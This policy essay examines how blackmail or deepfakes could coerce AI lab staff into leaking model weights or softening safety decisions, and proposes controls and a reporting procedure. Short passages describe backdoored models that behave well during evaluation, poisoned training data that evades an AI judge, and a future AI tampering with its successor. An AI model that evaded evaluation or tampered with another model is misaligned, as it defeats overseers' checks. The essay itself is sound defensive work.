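The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the more specific of the two main sets of rules. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set a security goal that covers insider threats. The code's measures include background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights, limits on output and independent security reviews. A company may use different measures that achieve the same aims.

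Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. ASL-3 does not cover most people who can reach the weights, which fits awkwardly with a security goal that has to cover insiders. But it does cover "unsophisticated insiders", and Anthropic says it uses separate documents to deal with legal duties that go beyond its risk report.

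California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. This covers a coerced employee, but the law leaves the choice of controls to the developer. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A lab might therefore have no duty under that provision to report an engineer who copied a model for a blackmailer.

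Following such rules may not be enough to make a lab secure. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53. METR warned in the draft that it did not believe the framework was state of the art or reduced risks to an acceptable level.

### Which controls can outsiders confirm?

Anthropic's February 2026 report gives enough detail to compare its stated controls with the six that matter most for coercion. Its section on weight security gives no independent test results for any of the six. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme with general security standards such as ISO 27001, but that does not show whether one employee could get the weights out.

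In the table, "promised" means the company says it uses the control, and "unknown" means its list of notable controls doesn't show whether it does.

| Control | Promised, independently checked or unknown | What a lab would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Unknown | How many people can use, read or copy the weights |
| Two-person rule | Promised, with some details redacted | Whether it also covers changes by administrators, and who picks the approver |
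| No standing privileges | Partly promised: privileged cloud accounts need a new login every hour | Whether anyone still has persistent access |
| Limits on outgoing data | Promised, without a figure | How long one person, or two, would need to copy a useful part of the weights |
| Confidential computing | Unknown | Whether an administrator can read the weights while a model is running |
| Tamper-evident logs | Partly promised: central logs and automatic alerts | Whether an administrator can edit the logs or turn them off |

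## Could coercion change a safety decision?

The controls that stop a coerced engineer from copying model weights do little against a blackmailer who wants to influence a safety decision. A coerced evaluator can choose an easier test, leave one out, or wait until after the release to mention a worrying result. An approver can accept a risk that she would normally question. No data leaves the lab, and colleagues who disagree with her may think she is careless or in a hurry without suspecting a threat.

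The recent criminal cases at AI companies involved secrets, not safety decisions. But a coerced decision would be much harder to recognise than stolen secrets. Investigators can find a stolen file on a laptop, whereas a lenient judgement looks the same whether its author was frightened, tired or wrong. Few such cases would therefore become public even if they happened.

### One release decision, step by step

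OpenAI has published enough about how it makes safety decisions for an outsider to trace one. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing new models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" ability in one of these areas needs strong safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" ability needs them even during development. Suppose a new model may be good enough at hacking to count as High.

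Evaluators start with tests that have score levels chosen in advance. A high score suggests that the model may have reached the threshold, and a low score on some tests can help rule it out. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it treats a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better methods might reveal more. A coerced evaluator could make a half-hearted attempt and truthfully report the resulting low score.

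Forcing an evaluator to leave out a test might not help a blackmailer who wants the model released. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that it was, so a missing result could delay the release. The evaluator would instead have to produce a reassuring result, which another team could try to repeat. A missing result could be enough for a competitor who wants a delay.

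The results then go into written reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and the people writing those reports decide what to emphasise. METR (2026) found problems at this stage when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

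METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. The miscount may have been accidental, but a coerced author could miscount in the same way on purpose. METR also had unpublished material from Anthropic that an ordinary reader would not have.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reviews the reports. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's announcement of the framework. OpenAI says that deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A coerced member could argue for a lenient reading of that evidence without saying anything false, though the other members would have seen the same reports and could object.

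OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might change that judgment, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The table marks where one coerced person could determine the outcome. Its last two columns are inferences from the published process.

| Step | What a coerced person could do | Is one person's word decisive? | Who could catch it |
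|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test half-heartedly; stop early | Yes, if nobody repeats the test | A second team |
| Report | Leave out a caveat; delay a warning | Yes, if reviewers see only the summary | Anyone who reads the raw results |
| Advisory group | Argue for a lenient reading | Usually not | The other members |
| Leadership sign-off | Approve despite the advice, or block a safe release | Yes, if one executive decides | The board committee |
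| Board oversight | Ask no questions; play down a concern | Not if other members are active | The rest of the committee |

The process can also move fast. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of results. Under the 2025 framework, the company must halt further development of a model rated Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, so a great deal of money can depend on one judgement.

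An outsider would have had only days to learn that the decision was coming, find someone with a say in it and make a threat. A blackmailer would probably need to control that person already, or have another source inside.

The decision to approve a model for internal use gets less outside attention than the decision to release it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that labs use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026, about six weeks before announcing it. California and New York require developers to explain how they review safeguards before extensive internal use as well as before release. But if someone coerced the person who approved internal use, no outside user could test the model and notice the problem.

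### Hidden changes to a model

A coerced employee could also secretly change the model instead of trying to influence the decision. Everyone who tested and approved the model might then act honestly and still release one that served the blackmailer.

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to attempt this. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely, but expect terrorists to succeed less often because they would have to use cruder methods. They also worry that a future AI model might tamper with its successor. They list ideology, personal grievances and recruitment by a foreign service among insiders' motives, but not threats. They expect the risk of prosecution to deter some insiders, but it may be less effective on someone who expects a blackmailer to ruin her immediately if she refuses.

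Banerjee and Aarne think executives need particular scrutiny because they can overrule internal checks. They cite the scandals at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as warnings about power without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, since its engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and made the car run cleaner during it. A model with a hidden backdoor could similarly behave well during its evaluation. The three scandals are evidence that executives can get past internal checks, but they are not evidence that executives give in to threats.

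To catch tampering, Banerjee and Aarne would have labs record every change to the training data and require several people to approve each one. Labs would also plant known bad samples to check whether the data filters still catch them. Auditors would examine the model after each stage of training, including its internal workings, because testing its answers alone is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Before release, several people would approve the model, and someone independent would compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the version going live was the approved one. This comparison could expose an administrator who swapped the model after sign-off.

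Fingerprints are much less useful during training, because the constantly changing weights leave no fixed version to compare. The people who train the model therefore work at the stage that is hardest to verify. Auditing the data has limits too. In an experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend using models as if someone might have compromised them, with close monitoring and few permissions. Those precautions don't depend on knowing who tampered with the model or why.

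### Discrediting someone instead of coercing them

Someone who cannot control a safety researcher may try to discredit her. A fake recording could show an evaluator joking about having invented results, and fake messages could make a whistleblower seem to be working for a competitor. Because the attacker makes no demand, the target can't prevent publication by complying and has no threat to report until the material is out.

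According to police, Dazhon Darien's fake recording of his school's principal was an attack of this kind. In 2018 someone spread a fake pornographic video of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist. She later wrote that it had made her much more cautious about what she posted online, although nobody had offered to withdraw the video in return for her silence.

An attacker at a lab might need the fake to work only briefly. Police took about three months to arrest Darien, while OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra within days. If a lab suspends an evaluator while it investigates, she could miss the decision, and some colleagues may still doubt her after the lab clears her.

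The best protection for a safety evaluator is to make her findings depend as little as possible on her reputation. If she has saved the raw results and another team can repeat the test, the evidence against the model remains even if people believe fabricated material about her. A whistleblower is harder to protect this way because outsiders may be unable to see the confidential documents that would support her. A board member often contributes judgement rather than test results, so there may be nothing for others to repeat.

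A lab could decide in advance that an unverified recording is not enough to remove someone from a safety decision. But an executive who had taken money from a competitor could use the same rule to keep their role in the decision, by calling a real recording a deepfake.

### Splitting the decision

Having a second team repeat a test forces a blackmailer to influence that team too, provided it chooses its own methods and does not start from the first team's answer. Requiring written reasons also makes a coerced approver's task harder, because she has to produce an argument that will withstand questions from people who know the subject.

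Giving several people a vote helps too, but the voting rule matters. Suppose a blackmailer threatens every voter, each independently has a 5 per cent chance of giving in, and all would otherwise make the right choice.

| Who decides | Chance of forcing an unsafe release | Chance of blocking a safe release |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 5% |
| Two people, who must both approve | 0.25% | 9.75% |
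| Three people, by majority | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Requiring two approvals makes an unsafe release much less likely, but it nearly doubles the chance that a competitor could force a delay. A lab might accept this, because it can reverse a delay more easily than a release. The 5 per cent is a guess, and people who answer to the same executive are not independent. If an executive can overrule the advisory group, a blackmailer needs to control only the executive, so the odds are those in the first row, however many advisers there are.

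A threatened approver also needs to be able to withdraw from a decision without giving a reason or harming her career. She can then truthfully tell the blackmailer that the decision is no longer hers. The lab should choose her replacement by a method the blackmailer can't predict. Otherwise he could threaten a strict approver to get her replaced by a lenient one.

### Outside evaluators

An evaluator who works for another organisation has less to fear from the lab's executives. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

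Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Staff are encouraged to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in a few agreed categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

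With this access, METR could notice that a test had disappeared from a report or that a result had changed between drafts. But Gyges (2026), writing a month before Anthropic announced the terms, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. Such ties would weaken the protection against coercion, because a former partner or mutual friend might know enough to threaten people at both METR and the company.

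OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on requests for more access during the six-week pilot.

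Some of the terms would still help if someone had coerced an executive. Transluce can take a dispute directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings. It can also publish which access requests OpenAI refused. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would not learn from its report that someone had softened a decision about one of those models.

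Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It can publicly explain the limits of its work, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under another condition, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a frightened engineer tells an Apollo researcher that her team dropped a test. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo found no other evidence, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the engineer had said.

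Redactions also make it harder for outsiders to check the evaluators. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, told a British parliamentary committee in December that the company would not share the unredacted version of a METR report on its research. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". If a blackmailer had influenced the evaluators, outsiders would have trouble noticing.

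Blackmailers can threaten evaluators as well as employees. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public AI models, and that in May attackers searched its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information, and the attacks targeted its computers rather than its staff. But a blackmailer targeting a team of six would have few people to research, and a fake that showed one of them taking a competitor's money could damage trust in the whole group. A lab that relies on one outside team would therefore benefit from having a second team repeat the most important tests.

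## How would a lab find out, and what should it do?

A coerced employee's work may look normal until she copies a file or signs an approval, so many employers also look for warning signs in the employee herself. Those signs come mostly from past cases in which the insider was troubled, resentful or short of money. An engineer threatened by a stranger with fabricated material may be none of these. Unless she tells someone, her lab may learn nothing until she has complied.

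### What insider-threat programmes look for

Insider-threat programmes are the teams, rules and software that employers use to catch insiders early. One influential guide for these programmes is the critical-path model, which Shaw and Sellers set out in 2015 in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*. They reviewed past cases and found four elements that tend to build up over time.

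Personal predispositions come first, such as a drinking problem, trouble getting on with people, a history of breaking rules or contacts in a hostile group. Stressors then add pressure. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, did most of his spying during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer. Colleagues can then see concerning behaviour, such as arguments, absences or security violations. The last element is a poor response from the organisation, which may ignore the problem or make it worse with an abrupt dismissal. Very few employees show all four, and a good response can still keep someone from becoming an insider threat.

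In one study, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. In another, 30 per cent of people who attacked the computer systems of critical infrastructure had significant earlier violations. In a third, 78 per cent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92 per cent had one before they handed over information.

The last two figures come from an unpublished manuscript, and Shaw and Sellers give no matching figures for loyal employees. Most people get a poor review or fall out with a colleague at some point. If 78 per cent of loyal staff had also done so, the figure for spies would be useless as a warning sign. The studies also cover only insiders who got caught, who may have behaved more erratically than those who didn't. Shaw and Sellers say that the science of judging security risks "remains in its infancy".

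In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw has since added stressors that affect whole organisations or communities, such as mergers and the Covid pandemic. He also describes tools based on the model. An analyst can score an employee in about 20 minutes, and software can search staff messages for unusual levels of anger, blame and victimisation.

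British practice relies less on prediction. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) divides personnel security into three parts: checks before an employer trusts someone, measures while that person has access, and foundations such as leadership and a good security culture. Reporting channels belong to the second part, alongside monitoring and access controls. Martin used to run CPNI, the British agency that produced the 2013 insider study, yet he and Mercer call the evidence base "flimsy" and write that practitioners are still struggling to find valid predictors of insider risk.

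Close monitoring can also backfire. Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016), in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, argue that too much of it alienates staff and can make insider attacks more likely. The researchers, mainly from Carnegie Mellon University's cybersecurity group CERT, asked people who knew about their organisations' insider cases to rate how well each organisation supported its staff, how fairly it treated them, and how often employees misused its computers. On five-point scales, an extra point for support was associated with a misuse rating about one point lower (95 per cent confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71), and an extra point for fair treatment with a rating 0.35 lower.

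This is weak evidence that support prevents misbehaviour. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017), only 23 of about 90 organisations took part, and one person answered for each. Someone who likes their employer might rate everything about it favourably. Moore and colleagues say the result may not apply to other organisations. Even so, the CERT National Insider Threat Center's *A New Best Practice* (2018) recommends that employers adopt positive incentives.

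*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* explains the theory that fair pay, flexible work and help in a crisis leave fewer people disgruntled. But a coerced engineer may already like her job, in which case reducing disgruntlement would not protect her. Support might still make her more willing to call the lab when a threat arrives, though the survey did not test this.

### Would the warning signs show?

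Shaw and Sellers's claim that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts" may be roughly true of people who volunteer to spy, but a blackmailer who can fabricate material can threaten a well-adjusted person as easily as a troubled one. The right-hand column of the table is an inference about how a well-adjusted person who is being blackmailed might appear to her employer.

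| Element | What past insiders often showed | What someone coerced with a fake might show |
|---|---|---|
| Predispositions | Alcohol problems, rule-breaking, risky contacts | Nothing unusual |
| Stressors | Months of trouble at work, at home or with money | One message, sent to a private phone |
| Concerning behaviour | Arguments, absences, security violations | A few days of distress that looks like illness |
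| Organisation's response | Neglect or an abrupt dismissal | None, because nobody knows |
| Harmful act | Planning that others sometimes notice | Ordinary access, used once |

Software that looks for anger at the company would probably miss her, because she is frightened of someone else. Colleagues might notice that she seems upset, but a sick child could explain that too. The first clear sign might be unusual access to files, which would appear only after she had started to comply.

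Even a fairly accurate warning system would mostly flag innocent people, because coerced insiders are rare. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees and blackmailers coerce two of them in a year. The figures in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Who is monitored | Coerced people flagged | Other people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is coerced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000; flags 50% of coerced staff and 1% of others | 1 | 50 | 2% |
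| All 5,000; flags 90% and 1% | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| All 5,000; flags 10% and 1%, because a fake leaves few signs | 0.2 | 50 | 0.4% |
| All 5,000; flags 50% and 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| 50 people who work directly with the weights, including both coerced; flags 50% and 1% | 1 | 0.5 | 68% |

Even a check that caught nearly every coerced employee would barely help, because the 50 false alarms would remain. If the lab repeated the first check every month and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 570 different people in a year. Putting all of them through security interviews could discourage staff from disclosing their troubles.

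The last row is much better because it covers few people, though it assumes the blackmailer chose both targets from that group. A lab therefore has good reason to watch closely what happens to its weights, and less to score the personalities of its whole staff.

Past blackmail would also be a poor warning sign, because a lab that used it would be treating many crime victims as suspects. At the rate given in RMIT University's *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images*, a workforce of 5,000 would include about 700 victims. *Sextortion Is Common, but Victims Receive Little Support* (Pijlman, 2026) covers a different population and found that 3.6 per cent of a representative Dutch panel had ever experienced sextortion, which would mean 180 victims in the same workforce.

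Monitoring can detect only what an employee does, so it misses a threat that she has received on her own phone and not yet acted on. The lab could help her most at that stage, but to find out in time it relies almost entirely on her reporting the threat or confiding in someone who does.

### Why people stay silent

Many victims of image-based abuse tell nobody. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. Of the victims, 30.9 per cent had told no one, 14.3 per cent had told someone only informally, and 38.8 per cent had reported the abuse to the police, another agency or an online platform. Another 15.9 per cent preferred not to say.

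Umbach and colleagues count 61.2 per cent as having made no formal report. That total includes people who declined to answer, so the true figure could be as low as 45 per cent. The survey covers people whose intimate images someone took, made or shared without their consent, as well as people who received threats, and the person responsible was usually a current or former partner. Victims of an anonymous blackmailer may therefore behave differently.

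Victims' reasons for staying silent included shame, doubt that anyone could help and a wish to deal with the problem privately. A Mexican man kept quiet so that people would not see him as weak. A Dutch woman thought she could do nothing because nobody had posted the images. A lab could address her worry by telling staff that they can report a threat even if the blackmailer has published nothing.

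Some of the shame that victims describe would not apply to a fake. A 28-year-old woman told Pijlman that she was ashamed of taking and sharing the photograph, and could not tell her family even though she trusted them. An engineer threatened with a fake has done neither, but she may fear that people will assume she did, and that her denial will sound the same as one from someone whose photograph is real.

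Some victims report even when they feel ashamed. Liggett O'Malley, Grosholz and Ozuni (2026) surveyed 222 men for *What Predicts Law Enforcement Reporting Among Male Sextortion Victims?* Those who felt guilt, shame or embarrassment were more likely to have gone to the police, while those with a depressed mood were less likely. Perhaps the men with the worst experiences felt more shame and also had more reason to report. The most secretive victims are probably missing from the sample, since everyone in it agreed to discuss the matter in a survey.

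Men who had paid were also more likely to report. If many of them went to the police only after paying, a lab that waits for such reports could hear about a threat after it has lost the document.

The most useful finding for an employer is that men who had told someone they trusted were more likely to report to the police. Pijlman describes a similar pattern, the "warm referral", in which a victim first talks to a friend, partner or relative and then goes to a professional. Neither study proves that confiding in someone causes victims to go to the police or a professional. But a lab could cheaply train some well-liked engineers to hear such disclosures and pass them on with the person's consent.

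Victims also want practical help. In the ten-country survey, 36.3 per cent of those who reported wanted someone to take the images down, 27.0 per cent wanted emotional support and 23.5 per cent wanted to know their options. About a third wanted the perpetrator punished. A hotline that offers only an investigation would leave out much of the help victims want.

### What should happen when someone reports?

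The procedure below is a proposal based on this evidence and on the cases of people who were threatened. The order of the steps matters because a blackmailer may allow only an hour or two.

**The lab should have a person answering a reporting line at all hours.** An employee should be able to call from her own phone without going through her manager, and the lab should tell her exactly who will learn of the call. The person who answers should first ask whether she is safe, then what the sender wants and by when, and can leave the question of whether the material is real for later.

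Her safety comes first because some victims harm themselves. Thorn's *The state of sextortion in 2025* (2025) reports that one in seven victims aged 13 to 20 did so. Adults may differ, but the communications officer in Shanghai killed himself after a blackmail attempt. Shaw suggests that suicidal thoughts may be a route into insider acts. Even so, a lab should keep counselling records separate from employees' risk scores, because using them would give frightened people a strong reason to say nothing.

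**The lab should promise in advance not to punish reporting.** The promise should cover dismissal, pay, promotion and future access, and apply before anyone knows whether the material is fake. It can't bind the police or the government officials who grant clearances. Clearance holders may already have a duty to report, which the lab can explain when they call to report the coercion.

**Next, she should preserve the evidence.** She should keep the original messages and files, along with account names, payment details and times, because screenshots lose information that investigators need. She should not send copies to colleagues for their opinion. If the material seems to show a child, possessing it may be a crime, so she and the lab should not copy it and should ask the police what to do.

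**An outside examiner should look at the file.** This spares the employee from having colleagues study a sexual image of her, and an independent report may carry more weight with her husband or a visa officer. Detectors miss many new fakes, so the lab should continue the rest of its response without waiting for the examiner's findings.

**The lab should contact the police or counterintelligence officers early, and should know in advance whom to call.** In the United States the FBI handles both extortion and foreign espionage, so the lab doesn't have to work out first whether the sender is a criminal or a state. *Sextortion*, a survey of 1,631 victims, lists barriers that victims faced when they sought police help alone: offenders in other countries, trouble proving who they were, and officers who blamed the victim. The police can also advise the targeted employee on whether to reply to the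 sender.

**Any change to her access should be short and routine.** For example, everyone who reports a threat could lose the power to export data or approve a release for 72 hours, while keeping full pay and doing other useful work. A rule that applies to everyone looks less like an accusation than a decision about one person does. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who attacked his former company's systems years after it dismissed him for spying on executives' messages. He said he did it because security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him. Although he was not a blackmail victim, his case is a reason not to send guards to an employee's desk.

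**Help should extend to her family and her visa.** The lab can offer a counsellor while she tells her husband, and pay for an immigration lawyer. A worker on an H-1B, a common American visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave, so a promise not to dismiss her matters more to her than to a citizen. If the threat is against her parents abroad, the lab can put her in touch with diplomats, but it should tell her that it can't protect her parents.

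**The lab should then review her recent actions with her.** They can go through the logs, change exposed passwords and list anything she sent. If she works on safety, someone else should repeat her recent tests and re-examine her approvals. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* recommends that investigators consider evidence in an employee's favour as well as evidence against her. The same logs could show that she took nothing.

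**Finally, the lab should warn colleagues without naming the target.** *Online sextortion*, an analysis of a decade of case reports, notes that some offenders name the co-workers, friends and relatives they will send the images to. Colleagues who expect a fake are less likely to believe or forward it, and a warning may prompt other targets to come forward. The lab should also tell other labs, because the same sender may have threatened one person at each.

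A lab can do some of this work long before anyone is threatened. University of South Florida's *Romantic scheme for financial gain* quotes researcher Roberta O'Malley as saying that identifying a victim's employer makes a threat feel more real and compliance more likely. The threat is less effective if the employer has already told all its staff to expect such fakes and will not punish anyone who reports one.

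### When part of it is true, or she has already complied

An employee should be able to get help without first separating the true parts of the compromising material from the false ones. The response team needs to know who sent the threat, what they want and when the deadline is. If the true part is an affair with a colleague, it may be none of the lab's business. If the employee's conduct broke a company rule, someone outside the response team should deal with that later, and the lab should tell staff this in advance. Otherwise the blackmailer can keep using the true part to stop her from asking for help.

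The lab can't ignore everything in the material that turns out to be true. Secret contact with a foreign official is itself a security concern, and if the material shows harassment, the person harassed deserves a hearing. The targeted employee may also need her own lawyer, since the company's lawyers represent the company. The lab could pay for one she chooses.

If a coerced employee has already sent a document, a prompt report is still valuable because it can prevent a second, larger demand. The lab can promise to count a quick report heavily in her favour, although it can't guarantee that prosecutors will be lenient. This benefit should shrink gradually the longer she waits, because a strict deadline of, say, three days would leave her with nothing to gain by confessing on the fourth.

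A thief could abuse such a rule by claiming that someone forced him to steal, and he could even fabricate the blackmail messages. Before treating him as a victim, investigators should look for evidence he didn't control, such as a messaging company's records or similar threats to other people, and check whether anyone paid him. These checks take time, so the lab should offer urgent help to everyone who asks without waiting for the results.

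### What can the law do?

American extortion law covers some demands more clearly than others. Federal law makes it a crime to send a threat to someone's reputation across state or national borders in order to extort money or another "thing of value". This probably covers a demand for secret documents or model weights, whether the compromising material is true or fake.

A demand for a favourable safety decision is less certain to count as extortion under federal law. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), someone had anonymously emailed a lawyer for New York State, threatening to reveal an alleged affair unless he recommended an investment in a particular fund. The Supreme Court overturned the fund manager's conviction under the main federal extortion statute because the recommendation was not property that he could obtain from the lawyer. A blackmailer who forces an evaluator to recommend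 a release might raise the same defence, although prosecutors could bring other charges, such as coercion under state law.

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This could help an engineer if a fake image of her appears on social media. But the removal rule does not apply to email, so it can't stop someone from sending the image to her husband. The act also does not cover a fake recording in which she offers to sell secrets, because that is not an intimate image.

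The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It may make such apps harder to find, but a blackmailer can still use a free model already on his own computer. The ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

Early evidence from the United States is discouraging. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examined what happened after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepfakes, a major site for fake sexual images, closed a week later. The study followed three other sites until the end of September and used activity in each site's other pornographic sections to predict how much fake material people would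 have posted there if neither event had happened.

Overall activity did not fall. Weekly posts exceeded predictions by about 737 in one site's section for fakes, about 103 in another site's AI-generated section, and about 3,294 on a 4chan request board. Two other categories did not change significantly. In a sample of 1,000 threads from the 4chan board, 86.1 per cent of the opening posts asked for fake sexual images, often of people described as wives, classmates or co-workers.

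Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro sometimes write that the two events caused the increases, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Activity on the first site began to rise in March, before either event, and 4chan had been offline for part of April. Their data also end before the 48-hour removal rule took effect. The study is reasonable evidence that passing a law and losing one big site did not quickly reduce the supply of fakes. It can't show whether blackmail fell, because a fake sent privately to one engineer never appears on a forum.

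Even a good law helps only if someone enforces it. Ms. Magazine's *Raped, Recorded, Shared—Then Abandoned by the System* (2026) describes interviews with survivors of sexual abuse involving technology, who all faced obstacles such as police failures, unclear legal options or inadequate responses from platforms. A lab's lawyers can write the removal requests and follow up with the police so that the employee doesn't have to.

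### An invented case, hour by hour

Nora is a fictional engineer who works at a lab on a visa. She really did have dinner with a male colleague at a conference last spring, and she never told her husband. The table shows how the procedure might work on a Tuesday night.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 21:10 | An anonymous account sends Nora a fake hotel-room recording with the right hotel and date. The sender wants one design document by midnight, or her husband and team will see it. |
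| 21:35 | She calls the lab's number. The duty officer asks whether she is safe and what the sender wants, but not whether the recording is real. |
| 22:00 | She saves the messages and the original file. The officer offers her a lawyer of her own. |
| 22:20 | The standard 72-hour rule starts. Nora can't export data or approve changes, and her manager hears only that she is working on something else. |
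| 22:45 | With a counsellor on the line, she tells her husband that the dinner happened and the recording is fake. He is upset about the dinner. |
| 23:15 | The lab's FBI contact takes a report and advises her not to reply for now. |
| 00:00 | The deadline passes. She has sent nothing. |
| 00:25 | The sender emails the recording to her husband and six colleagues. |
| 00:50 | The lab warns all staff, without naming her, that someone is sending fabricated material. It asks them not to open or forward it, and to call if they have received a demand. |
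| 09:00 | Two other employees report demands from the previous week. One of them has already sent a document. |
| 11:00 | An outside examiner receives Nora's file. The lab and the second employee start listing what the document exposed. |
| Friday, 22:20 | The review of Nora's recent actions has found nothing wrong, and her normal access returns. The examiner has not finished. |

The 25 minutes before Nora calls are the most dangerous part of the night. If she sends the document at 21:30, the lab's logs may show nothing unusual, because she is allowed to read it. She could still call at 21:35. The officer would treat her the same way, but would also warn her to expect a second demand and would start limiting the damage from the document.

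Even with the procedure, six colleagues receive the recording, some may watch it, and her husband may keep wondering about the dinner. But the sender doesn't get the document, and the lab learns of two threats its monitoring had missed.

### What have the labs said?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both become more open about insider risk, but the public accounts of their work mainly cover training, hiring, vetting and monitoring. An outsider can't tell from those accounts what would happen to an employee who called at night about a fake recording.

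Either company may have a detailed procedure that it shares only with staff, and secrecy would make sense for some parts, such as how it filters email. But a lab could safely publish its promise not to punish people who report. Employees' relatives and anyone thinking of coercing an employee could then read it too.
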